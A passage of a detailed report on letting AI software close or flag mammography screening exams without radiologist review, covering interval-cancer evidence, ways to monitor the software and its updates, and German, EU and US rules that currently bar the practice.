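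*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports an experiment with 758 Swedish exams, half of them with cancer. After double reading and consensus, the readers had 81 percent sensitivity and 67 percent specificity. The radiologists who originally read the same exams in routine screening had 61 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity.

These results look like a change in how much suspicion a reader needs before calling an exam abnormal. Such a change moves the reader along the receiver operating characteristic curve but does not necessarily improve the curve. Evans and colleagues cite earlier laboratory work in which the area under the curve stayed the same when the share of cancers changed. For decision referral, this would mean that radiologists find more cancers among the referred exams but also raise more false alarms.

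A shift as large as the one in Boston would undo the gain in specificity. In the earlier reconstruction of the German results, the reader raises 3.7 false alarms in the referred band per 100 healthy women, and the gain disappears at 4.6. An increase proportional to Boston's would raise that to 5.0. In exchange, the reader would miss about 3 cancers in the band instead of 7 per 100.

The real shift is probably much smaller. In both experiments, cancer went from rare to present in half of all exams, whereas in PRAIM it went from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. The exams that Evans and colleagues inserted in the hospital raised the share from about 0.3 to 1 percent, which they considered too small a rise to matter. Both experiments also compared real clinical work with a laboratory session in which no patient's care was at stake, and the Swedish one used different radiologists, who had no earlier images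 to consult.

Radiologists' beliefs about the list may matter more than the actual rate. PRAIM's AI group sent a higher share of untagged exams to a conference, which would fit this, although the two groups were not comparable. A programme could check by comparing its readers' false alarms on referred exams before and after it starts letting AI settle the others.

### Shorter lists, harder exams

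Decision referral could increase or reduce fatigue. Radiologists would read fewer exams, but they would lose the easy ones that take only a few seconds. With PRAIM's reading times, the average would rise from about 51 seconds per exam to 67. If the harder exams slowed radiologists further, the average would have to reach 118 seconds before all the time saved was lost.

Evidence on long sessions is mixed. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, a study of Norwegian screening, notes that reading exams in uninterrupted batches reduced recalls in earlier studies without affecting how many cancers radiologists found. It also warns that reading hundreds of mammograms may tire them and make them less vigilant. Batches may reduce recalls because a run of ordinary exams helps a reader judge what is normal. If so, radiologists who read only doubtful exams might lose some of this benefit.

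Radiologists would also get less practice. A German reader who covers 5,000 women a year now sees about 30 cancers. If the software decided the exams at both ends of the scale, as in the 2022 simulation, the same reader would have about 1,750 exams and 10 or 11 cancers. To keep reading 5,000 exams a year, the reader would have to cover more than 14,000 women. A programme would have to either use fewer readers, each covering a larger area, or accept that its readers see fewer mammograms. Neither the German nor the Dutch simulation estimates how accurate such readers would be after a few years.

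## Cancers that neither reader found at screening

The 2022 German simulation left out interval cancers, which occur in about 200 of every 100,000 women screened. It therefore didn't count a safety-net flag on one of these cases as a gain or a false alarm, or a "normal" tag as a miss.

Leaving these exams out biases the comparison against the AI, but including them biases it in the AI's favour. The programme missed every interval cancer by definition, so even software that flagged exams at random would flag more of them. To show a benefit, an AI has to flag a much larger share of interval cancers than of exams in general, and the flags have to lead to a diagnosis.

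Many interval cancers show nothing on the screening exam that could be flagged. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* lists three classes that radiologists use when they look back at the exam: true negative, minimal signs and false negative. A true negative exam shows no cancer even in hindsight. Minimal signs are visible but very subtle. In a false negative, the cancer was probably visible and the readers missed it.

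### The German interval cancers

In *AI-based prevention of interval cancers in a national mammography screening program* (2022), Byng and co-authors from Vara and the screening programme's reference centre in Oldenburg tested Vara's software on the screening exams of 2,396 women who later had an interval cancer. The women were diagnosed in north-western Germany between March 2006 and May 2018, and the software's network was trained only on screen-detected cancers, according to *AI Catches What Radiologists Miss on Breast Screening* (2022).

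The researchers set the threshold at 99 percent specificity, which corresponds to SN@0.99. They counted a cancer as found only if the software also marked the right place:

| Class in hindsight | Interval cancers | Flagged in the right place |
|---|---|---|
| False negative | 374 | 103 (27.5%) |
| Minimal signs | 468 | 57 (12.2%) |
| Others | 1,554 | about 44 (2.8%) |
| All | 2,396 | about 204 (8.5%) |

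The last two rows assume that Byng's 2.8 percent for the remaining cases is a share of those 1,554. In these cases, the software marked the spot where a cancer later appeared, although the women had shown no signs of one.

A safety net this strict would flag about 17 of the 200 interval cancers in 100,000 women, along with about 990 healthy women. That is far better than chance, but it would still miss more than nine in ten interval cancers. The ones it could catch matter, because about 21 percent of the cancers visible in hindsight were advanced or metastatic by the time doctors diagnosed them.

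### The simulation of the whole programme

Bunk presented a simulation that used the same number of interval cancers, presumably from the same exams, at the European Congress of Radiology in July 2022. He and his co-authors, four of the seven at Vara, added 2,105 screen-detected cancers and 20,000 normal exams, for a total of 24,501 exams from eight German screening units. At the NT@0.98+SN@0.99 setting, the programme's sensitivity rose 3.9 percentage points (2.8 to 5.2) from 59.7 percent. The software detected 20.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had missed and tagged 50.7 percent of exams as normal for each radiologist.

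These figures don't obviously fit together. A programme with a sensitivity of 59.7 percent misses 40.3 percent of cancers, and finding 20.5 percent of those would raise sensitivity by 8.3 points. Normal triage should miss at most 2 percent of the screen-detected cancers at this setting, which would reduce the gain by about 1.2 points. The software must therefore have found roughly 10 to 13 percent of all the missed cancers. The 20.5 percent may refer to a smaller group, such as the interval cancers visible in hindsight, of which Byng's team found 19 percent (160 of 842). Bunk does not explain how he calculated either figure.

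The starting point of 59.7 percent is also unexplained. Dividing the 2,105 screen-detected cancers by all 4,501 gives 46.8 percent, so the researchers must have weighted the exams or counted differently. A rate of 59.7 percent is low for Germany, where the screening programme detected 69.9 to 71.7 percent of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The numbers in the G-BA's leaflet imply a rate of about 75 percent.

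This inflates the gain, because the safety net can find more cancers when the programme misses more. If the software flags 10 to 13 percent of missed cancers and the programme misses only 25 percent, the gain shrinks to about 1.7 to 2.4 points. That is 13 to 19 more cancers found per 100,000 women, if every flagged cancer leads to a diagnosis. The abstract contains no figures on recalls or false alarms, so it is unknown how many would come with those extra detections.

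### A million Norwegian exams

Researchers without ties to Vara have since tested the software on far more exams. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran version 2.8 on exams that Norwegian women had between 2004 and 2021. The exams included 5,977 screen-detected and 1,812 interval cancers. The researchers ranked the exams by each of the software's two scores and set thresholds at round percentages of the ranked exams, rather than at a fixed sensitivity or specificity.

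The 1 percent of exams with the highest safety-net scores included 147 interval cancers, or 8.1 percent of all interval cancers, very close to the German share. The top 3 percent included 344, or 19.0 percent. One or both radiologists had already sent 51 of the 147 to the consensus meeting, which dismissed most of them and sent 21 on to further tests that found nothing. The software alone flagged the other 96. Both radiologists had given the lowest possible score to 226 of the 344 cancers in the top 3 percent.

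Normal triage has to be paid for out of these cancers. If the software closed the lowest-scoring 70 percent of exams unread, the programme would lose 107 screen-detected cancers, and its sensitivity would fall from 76.7 to 75.3 percent. Closing 50 percent would lose 21. The share of flagged interval cancers that a conference must confirm to make up the loss follows from the published counts:

| Exams closed | Screen-detected cancers lost | Exams flagged | Interval cancers flagged by the software alone | Share to confirm to break even |
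|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 | 1% | 96 | 22% |
| 50% | 21 | 3% | 226 | 9% |
| 70% | 107 | 1% | 96 | impossible |
| 70% | 107 | 3% | 226 | 47% |

The table leaves out cancers that the safety net would find now instead of at the next screening round. Including them would make it easier to break even. But Hovda and colleagues didn't know which areas the software had marked as suspicious, and some of these flags would have pointed to the wrong place. In Byng's data, the software marked somewhere other than the tumour in 10 of the 113 false negatives it flagged.

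The interval cancers that the safety net flags are also, on average, less aggressive. Of the invasive interval cancers in the highest-scoring 3 percent, 25 percent were grade 3 and 7 percent were triple-negative, a fast-growing type with fewer treatment options. Among the interval cancers in the lowest-scoring 70 percent, the figures were 39 and 19 percent. Many of these low-scoring tumours were probably too small to see, or not there at all, on the day of the exam. About a third of the flagged cancers had still reached the lymph nodes by the time of diagnosis.

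### Would a conference confirm the flags?

An interval cancer is by definition one that radiologists looked at and let pass, so there is every reason to think they might do so again. In PRAIM, they rejected about half of the alerts they saw. Other studies sent flagged exams directly to a second look:

| | Recalled | Led to a cancer diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, alerts shown | 24% of 2,233 | 9.1% |
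| Lehnen and colleagues, exams added by AI | 17% of 861 | 1.2% |
| ScreenTrustCAD, flagged by AI alone | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| de Vries and colleagues, exams added by AI | 4% of 1,345 | 0.8% |

PRAIM's alerts did much better partly because its upper threshold was stricter and partly because the other reader had sometimes flagged the same exam. The other three rows contain only exams that no radiologist had found suspicious enough to pass on for further review.

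Lehnen and colleagues used Transpara, a competing product, as a third reader for 15,356 women in a German screening unit. The two radiologists had found 105 cancers, and the conference confirmed ten more that only the software had flagged. Nine of the ten were invasive, all of a slow-growing, hormone-sensitive type, whereas four of the 13 cancers that the software missed were triple-negative. The software's flags also raised the number of recalls from 689 to 838.

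In ScreenTrustCAD, the conference was probably too sceptical of the AI. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the conference recalled 4.6 percent of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2 percent of those flagged by a single radiologist. Among the recalled women, 22 percent of those flagged by the AI had cancer, against 3.4 percent of those flagged by a radiologist. An AI flag was therefore about twice as likely to lead to a diagnosis, although the conference acted on it a third as often. Recalling more of the women flagged by the AI would surely have found more cancers, but nobody will know how many until the researchers count the interval cancers.

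The most direct evidence comes from Britain. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), Google's AI replaced the second reader on past exams from two London centres. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated the cases as they would in the clinic. Follow-up over 39 months showed which of the 45,602 women were later found to have cancer.

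| Cancers picked out | Two human readers, before arbitration | After | One reader and AI, before arbitration | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Cancers found in the next round (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |

The AI more than doubled the number of interval cancers that reached arbitration, but arbitrators then dismissed almost three-quarters of them. The remaining difference was four cancers, which could easily be due to chance.

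The arbitrators had reasons for clearing 93 women with cancer whom the AI had correctly flagged. The researchers knew the location of the tumour for 84 of them. In 36 of these women the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators were right to reject the mark but missed the cancer. In another 20 it had marked the tumour but other spots as well. Three-quarters of the 93 had earlier mammograms, which Google's system does not use, and the readers often said that these had changed their decision. A spot that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually, but not always, harmless. Cancer was also rare among the cases the arbitrators read, since 8,148 of the 8,732 were negative.

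Vara's system may do better. The versions used in PRAIM took earlier images into account and flagged far fewer exams, so each alert should carry more weight. But if a German conference confirmed only about a quarter of the flagged interval cancers, as the London readers did, decision referral would still come out ahead in the Norwegian data with 50 percent of exams closed, but behind with 70 percent. The 3.9-point gain in Bunk's simulation would shrink to between 0.2 and 1.1 points. Recalling women on a flag alone, as in the Dutch simulation, would avoid this loss, but many more healthy women would be called back.

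### Interval cancers in MASAI

Only a trial with follow-up can show whether women end up with fewer interval cancers, and so far the evidence comes from a different design. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every exam, and the AI also marked suspicious spots. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the results for 105,915 women:

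| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| of which invasive | 75 | 89 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20 percent higher. The result narrowly met that condition, but it doesn't show that AI prevented interval cancers.

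The rise in sensitivity from 73.8 to 80.5 percent is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but about two-thirds of it would have occurred even if no interval cancers had been avoided. Finding 76 more cancers at screening is enough to raise sensitivity to 78.4 percent (338 out of 338 + 93). There were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the 76 must be cancers that would otherwise have been found in the next round or later, or never. Bunk's simulation doesn't have this problem, because doctors had diagnosed every cancer in it without the software's help.

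MASAI provides little evidence about closing exams unread, and a trial of that practice with the same number of women probably couldn't settle the question either. At the Norwegian rate, closing 70 percent of exams would miss about 6 cancers among 53,000 women that screening would otherwise have detected, and some of those would be found only at the next screening. Even 6 more interval cancers, on a base of 82 or 93, would be well within chance.

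### The missing follow-up of PRAIM

PRAIM is about four times as large as MASAI but has not yet reported interval cancer results. The University of Lübeck's project record gives April 2025 as the end of the study and lists no findings beyond the paper on detection and recall.

Counting interval cancers is unusually hard in Germany because researchers have to match screening records with cancer registries. The country has eleven registries, each with its own legal basis, and strict data protection rules. By 2023, only two federal states had published interval cancer rates, for the years 2005 to 2011.

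## Supervising and permitting decisions that no radiologist reviews

Eisemann and colleagues could count the cancers among the exams their software had tagged as normal because radiologists read those exams anyway. A programme that stops reading them loses that count and needs other ways to notice when the software starts making more mistakes. In Germany, it would also need a change in the rules.

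### What a programme can watch

A change in the share of exams in each band is the earliest warning. The median PRAIM site screened about 40,000 women in 20 months, or 2,000 a month. If the software normally closes 57 percent of exams, chance will rarely move a site's monthly figure by more than about 2 points, so a 5-point shift caused by a new machine would be noticeable within weeks. The safety net is harder to monitor because it flags only about 30 exams a month at such a site, and anything from 20 to 40 is ordinary variation.

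The share of exams that the software closes can change even when nothing is wrong. Germany's environment ministry (Bundesumweltministerium) expects about 600,000 extra exams a year, on top of 3.5 million, under its draft *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Brustkrebs-Früherkennungs-Verordnung*, which would admit women from the age of 45. Younger women have denser breasts on average, so the software may close a smaller share of their exams. If it closed 45 percent of them instead of 57, the national share would fall by nearly 2 percentage points. A programme therefore has to compare the shares for women of the same age group, examined on the same type of machine.

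The bigger weakness is that more than 99 percent of exams are normal, so the share in each band mostly reflects how the software scores healthy women. In a population of 100,000, normal triage at the main German setting closes about 62,500 exams of healthy women and 18 of women with cancer. If a fault raised the 18 to 36, the share of closed exams would rise by 0.02 percentage points.

Detection rates are a more relevant measure, but they vary too much at a single site to show the effect of normal triage. A site with 24,000 exams a year finds about 150 cancers, give or take 24 by chance. If normal triage missed 3 percent of them, the site would find only 4 or 5 fewer.

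Fan and colleagues show that the positive predictive value of a recall, the share of recalled women who have cancer, must also rise when software closes exams, provided the software does better than guessing. Suppose a poor system closes the exams of half of the healthy women and a fifth of the women with cancer. If false alarms are spread evenly, recalls of healthy women fall from 3,400 to 1,700 per 100,000 and detected cancers from 600 to 480. The predictive value rises from 15 to 22 percent, even though the programme misses 120 cancers it would otherwise have detected.

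The G-BA directive (2026) lists eleven indicators for evaluating the German programme, none of which concerns software. Every three months, screening units send the data for five of them, including recalls, detected cancers and predictive values, to a reference centre, one of the regional bodies that supervise quality. In PRAIM, the manufacturer monitored the AI's output live, as part of the surveillance that device law requires. A programme that closed exams without a radiologist reading them would have to combine the screening and AI data, storing the score, the software version and the machine type with each woman's outcome. It would be safer for the reference centres to do this than for the company that sells the software.

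### What an update does to a fixed threshold

PRAIM's software went from version 1.0.5 to 2.6.2 in ten updates, three of which changed the AI models. A new model scores exams on its own scale, so an old threshold can divide the exams at a different point even if the new model ranks them exactly as the old one did.

If an update makes a network more confident by multiplying every value z, the number it converts into a score, by 1.2, an exam that used to score 0.14 will score 0.10, and one that used to score 0.86 will score 0.90. With thresholds fixed at 0.10 and 0.90, the software closes exams that radiologists used to read and flags more exams at the other end. The referred band shrinks, although the network is no better at identifying which women have cancer.

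Developers can correct this by running both versions on the same past exams and choosing new thresholds that close and flag the same shares. That restores the workload but not necessarily the safety, because the new network may close different cancers. Developers therefore also have to compare the versions on exams with cancer. Using the same cancers for both makes the test much more sensitive. For example, if the old version closes 90 of 3,000 archived cancers and the new one closes 110, with 60 in common, the old version closes 30 that the new one doesn't, and the new one closes 50 that the old one doesn't. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3 percent of the time. If each version were tested on a different set of 3,000 cancers, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 90 and 110 about 15 percent of the time.

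Germany's screening programme finds enough cancers for such a test. According to the Bundesamt für Strahlenschutz's *Überprüfung der Brustkrebsfrüherkennung mittels Röntgenmammographie* (2025), a review by the federal radiation protection office, the programme screened more than 3 million women in 2021 and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000, or more than 18,000. An archive of this kind makes it possible to test an update before it affects any woman. But it contains only cancers that radiologists found, and it will lack images from new machines.

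The G-BA's directive already requires human readers to judge a collection of past exams every year, and a reader who fails badly twice loses the permit to read. A programme could test every software version on a similar collection, as long as the developer cannot train on it.

### Finding the cancers in closed exams

Radiologists could also re-read a random sample of the closed exams. At PRAIM's rate of one cancer in about 5,800 tagged exams, a sample of 10,000 would yield about two cancers, and almost one audit in five would find none. If the software began closing twice as many cancers, the average audit would find between three and four, but about a quarter of audits would find three or more even if nothing had changed.

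To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, auditors need to read about 50,000 closed exams. At PRAIM's average of 39 seconds per tagged exam, that takes one reader about 540 hours. This is a small workload for the whole country, where the software would close about 2 million exams a year. But the median PRAIM site would close only about 13,600 a year, so reaching 50,000 would take almost four years even if auditors read every one. Random audits can therefore check a software version nationally but not at a single site, and they would struggle to check a rare type of machine.

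The auditors also need to stay alert while reading thousands of exams they expect to be normal. PRAIM's AI group found fewer cancers per exam tagged normal than the control group, possibly because the tags reassured its readers. So a programme would be wise to mix the audit exams into ordinary worklists without marking them.

Audits near the lower threshold find more cancers for the same effort. In the German simulation, NT@0.97 closed 63.0 percent of normal exams and NT@0.99 closed 44.5 percent. If the thresholds behaved as they did on the validation data, the exams closed only at NT@0.97 are 29 percent of all exams closed at that setting and contain two-thirds of the closed cancers. An audit of only those exams would find a little more than twice as many cancers as a random audit of the same size, or about four in 10,000 exams at PRAIM's rate.

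Even with the best split, which takes about half of the sample from the strip and half from the exams below it, this reduces the number of exams needed to estimate the total by only about 14 percent. The cancers far below the threshold are rare but make up a third of the total, and finding them still takes as much reading. An audit near the threshold would miss them. If scores run low on an unfamiliar machine, as they did on one type of machine in Switzerland, obvious tumours could also end up far below the threshold.

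Waiting for the women's later diagnoses requires no extra reading. If a woman with a closed exam has cancer at her next screening, the directive requires the readers to consult the earlier images, so they will see what the software closed. For cancers diagnosed between screenings, the programme has to match its records with the cancer registries, normally once a year. Experts then sort the cases into five categories: true interval cancer, radiologically occult, minimal signs, false negative and unclassifiable. If the software had closed the exam, these experts would be the first people to look at the images.

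Sorting the interval cancers is essential because most are not the software's fault. Suppose 100 of the 200 interval cancers per 100,000 women came from exams the software closed. Doubling the number of missed cancers would add at most 18 to that 100, and chance alone can move the count by 20 in either direction. The total could therefore hide a serious decline in the software's performance, so it has to be judged on the false negatives alone.

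The main drawback is the delay. For an exam in December 2027, the interval ends in December 2029, and the organisation that runs the programme has two years after each evaluation period to report its results. If the manufacturer replaced the model as often as it did during PRAIM, it would do so three or four times before the first complete counts arrived. From January 2027, women can also object to the registry match. Screening units will report how many object, but not whether those women have a different risk of cancer.

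| Check | Earliest result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Archived cancers, before an update | Before release | Problems with new machines; cancers that no reader found |
| Share of exams in each band | Weeks | Faults that affect only cancers |
| Random audit of closed exams | Weeks to months | Anything short of a doubling, unless the audit is very large |
| Audit near the lower threshold | Weeks to months | Cancers with very low scores |
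| Cancers at the next screening | About two years | Women who do not return |
| Match with cancer registries | More than two years | Women who object to the match |

### Why Germany does not allow it yet

German law permits X-ray screening of people without symptoms only where a regulation provides for it, because most of them get a dose of radiation and no medical benefit. For breast cancer, that regulation is the Bundesumweltministerium's *Brustkrebs-Früherkennungs-Verordnung* (2018). Section 7 requires two people to read each exam independently. In the original wording, if one of them is in the first year of screening work, a third person must also read the exam. The G-BA's directive separately requires two physicians. A screening unit that closed exams that no person had read would therefore break both sets of rules.

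Under section 1 of the regulation, a unit that follows the G-BA's current directive counts as meeting the regulation's requirements, including section 7. Read literally, this would allow the G-BA to let software close exams by changing its own directive. It is far from certain that a court would accept a directive that removed the readers the regulation requires.

The Bundesumweltministerium has so far responded to staff shortages by making it easier to find staff. Its draft for the 2024 amendment, *Erste Verordnung zur Änderung der Brustkrebs-Früherkennungs-Verordnung*, proposed easing staffing requirements so that more people could read mammograms. The draft for the second amendment would let trained medical assistants take the images without a doctor on site if they have examined more than 700 women under direct supervision in the past twelve months and the supervising doctor can intervene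 and see all the images at any time. It would not change the rule on two readers. The legal basis for screening women from 45 has been in place since March 2026, according to the G-BA (2026).

The radiation protection office must review permitted screening exams at least every five years. In a July 2025 report that does not discuss AI, it concluded that the conditions for mammography needed no change.

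Other German programmes allow software a larger role. Under the federal regulation on lung cancer screening (*Lungenkrebs-Früherkennungs-Verordnung*, copy from the Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg, 2024), one person reads each CT scan, first without detection software and then with it. A second person reads the scan only if the first finds something that needs follow-up. In QuaMaDi, a mammography programme, doctors have been able to use AI for the second reading since July 2025, according to the health insurer AOK (2025). In both programmes, at least one person reads every exam.

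### European and American rules

Vara received clearance in September 2026 to report clearly normal exams without a radiologist, so a product for this purpose may now be sold in Europe. The clearance does not override the German rules, because Article 1 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation does not affect national law on the organisation of health care, including rules on which professionals may use a device. The regulation has no general requirement that a person check each result, but it requires manufacturers to have evidence for the use they claim and to monitor the product after it goes on sale.

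The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act adds a duty of human oversight. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override their output and stop them. Oversight must match the system's risk and autonomy. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems. A mammography system that closed exams without a radiologist's review might therefore comply if someone monitored it closely and could switch it off, although regulators could take a stricter view. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest, but under either date they do not yet apply to a product on sale in December 2026.

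Data protection law may be the more immediate obstacle. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Telling a woman that her mammogram is normal when only AI has read it would arguably be such a decision. Exceptions that involve health data need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. If a programme relied on consent, it would have to keep human readers for every woman who refused, so it would save less reading work.

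The US Food and Drug Administration's category for radiological triage software covers programs that alert clinicians to urgent images without removing cases from the reading queue, so a manufacturer could not use this category for software that closes exams. Federal rules on mammography quality also require each report to name the physician who interpreted the exam. The agency does not object in principle to software that decides by itself, and in 2018 it authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist.

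Fan and colleagues, most of whom worked at the agency, suggest that their utility measure could serve as supporting evidence for devices that rule out cancer, though their paper is research and not agency policy. They point out that judging the closed exams directly requires the true outcomes of women who were never recalled, which are often missing.

### What radiologists and women accept

European breast radiologists support a more limited role for AI. In their society's recommendations, Schiaffino and colleagues describe AI tools as optional aids that a radiologist may overrule without giving a reason in the report. They think AI could at least partly replace one of two readers, provided programmes monitor recalls, biopsies and detected cancers. They would strongly recommend only tools that have reached the last of the World Health Organization's four phases of evidence, which involves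 continuous monitoring in use. DocCheck, a German site for medical professionals, quotes a guideline that using AI as a substitute could reduce the work of double reading with results at least as good.

Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines to define a setting in which AI-supported reading can replace double reading, after an assessment of the risks and the legal position. In PRAIM, sites informed women about the software, and the ethics committee waived individual consent. The waiver was easier to justify when two radiologists read every exam. If software settled exams without a radiologist, the programme's leaflet would have to explain this before a woman decided whether to attend.

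Women in screening programmes have generally positive attitudes to AI, Verboom told RSNA, but most want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. She expects that programmes may one day send some women home without a radiologist seeing their images, but added, "We're not there yet." The press release states that AI alone would decide to recall "19% of women". This must mean 19 percent of recalls, since the strategy recalls only 23.6 women per 1,000.

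Verboom suggested that people might find decision referral more acceptable if radiologists also reviewed the exams that the AI would recall. In the Dutch simulation, the AI would recall about 450 of every 100,000 women by itself, so having two radiologists check those exams would add only about 900 readings to a design that saves about 76,000. Meeting the wish for at least one radiologist per exam would add far more, because a single reading of every exam the AI closes as normal would use up about half of the saving.
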